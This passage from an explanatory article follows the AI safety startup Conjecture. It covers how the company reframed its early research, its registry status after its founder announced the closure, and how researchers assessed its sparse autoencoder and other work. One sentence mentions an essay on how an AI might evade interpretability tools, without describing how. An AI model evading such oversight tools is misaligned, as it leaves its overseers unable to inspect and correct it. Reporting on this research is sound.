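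The second row of the table shows how Conjecture reinterpreted its early work. In 2022 it pursued several directions as worthwhile in themselves, and decided to narrow them mainly because money was short. By February 2024 Leahy was describing the same period as a broad search, with "many months of dead ends" before the company found CoEm. He also admitted that most of what it had tried had not worked. The closing account likewise describes several approaches followed by CoEm.

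That outline undervalues the first year. Leahy listed interpretability as part of the search, and it produced the sparse autoencoder report. Other researchers took that work much further. CoEm, the approach the search supposedly led to, produced no published research results.

### What became of the company

Under British law, a company exists until the registrar removes it from the register, so announcing that a project is ending does not dissolve the company. A company can stay on the register for years without staff or customers.

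The available record is slightly too old to show what Leahy did with the company. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a page on a website that republishes company filings, describes the company as of January 2026, two months before the announcement. It had filed its accounts for 2024. Its next confirmation statement, an annual check of its registered details, was due by 22 March 2026, and its accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September. Those filings, or a notice that the company had applied for removal from the register, would answer the question.

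Endole lists Leahy as the only officer, but he also held the only board seat at launch, so the record does not show when Black or Alfour left. Alfour was still writing for Conjecture in December 2024, when he and Leahy published the roadmap. Black signed the November 2022 retrospective but is not named on the CoEm proposal or the roadmap.

It is more puzzling that Endole lists only one shareholder, since Conjecture had three founders and a group of investors. The founders and investors may have owned Conjecture Ltd through a parent company, or the count may be incomplete. Either way, it does not show how much of the investors' money was left or whether they got any of it back. The 2024 accounts may not help much, because small companies can file accounts of this type without an audit and without publishing their profit or loss.

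In June 2026, three months after Leahy's announcement, Conjecture still described itself on its website as having "a dedicated team of researchers and engineers" building language models and CoEm for customers. The page did not mention the closure. Leahy's figure of 20 staff dates from February 2024, and it is unclear how many remained at the end.

### What researchers made of the work

Researchers who knew Conjecture's work do not seem to have published responses to its closure, but their earlier comments give some idea of how they saw the company.

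When Omega published its critique in 2023, a commenter who knew Leahy agreed that the research had been disappointing. The commenter thought only a few posts had the expected quality and novelty, naming the polytope paper and the essay on how an AI might evade interpretability tools, and did not know whether to blame the company's secrecy, the usual troubles of a start-up or the difficulty of the problem. The pivot and the reported shortage of money make start-up troubles a more likely explanation for the later years, but they don't rule out the other two.

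Beren Millidge, who had worked on both the singular value decomposition (SVD) post and the sparse autoencoder report, looked back more favourably in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026). Written two months before Leahy's announcement, it lists Millidge's personal achievements since 2020, including joining Conjecture, getting into interpretability and having "helped start the SAE boom", the surge of interest in sparse autoencoders. Millidge has an obvious interest in that judgement, and Sharkey's estimate that the report had saved the field at most four months is more modest. But the report had far more influence than either of the posts that the 2023 commenter picked out.
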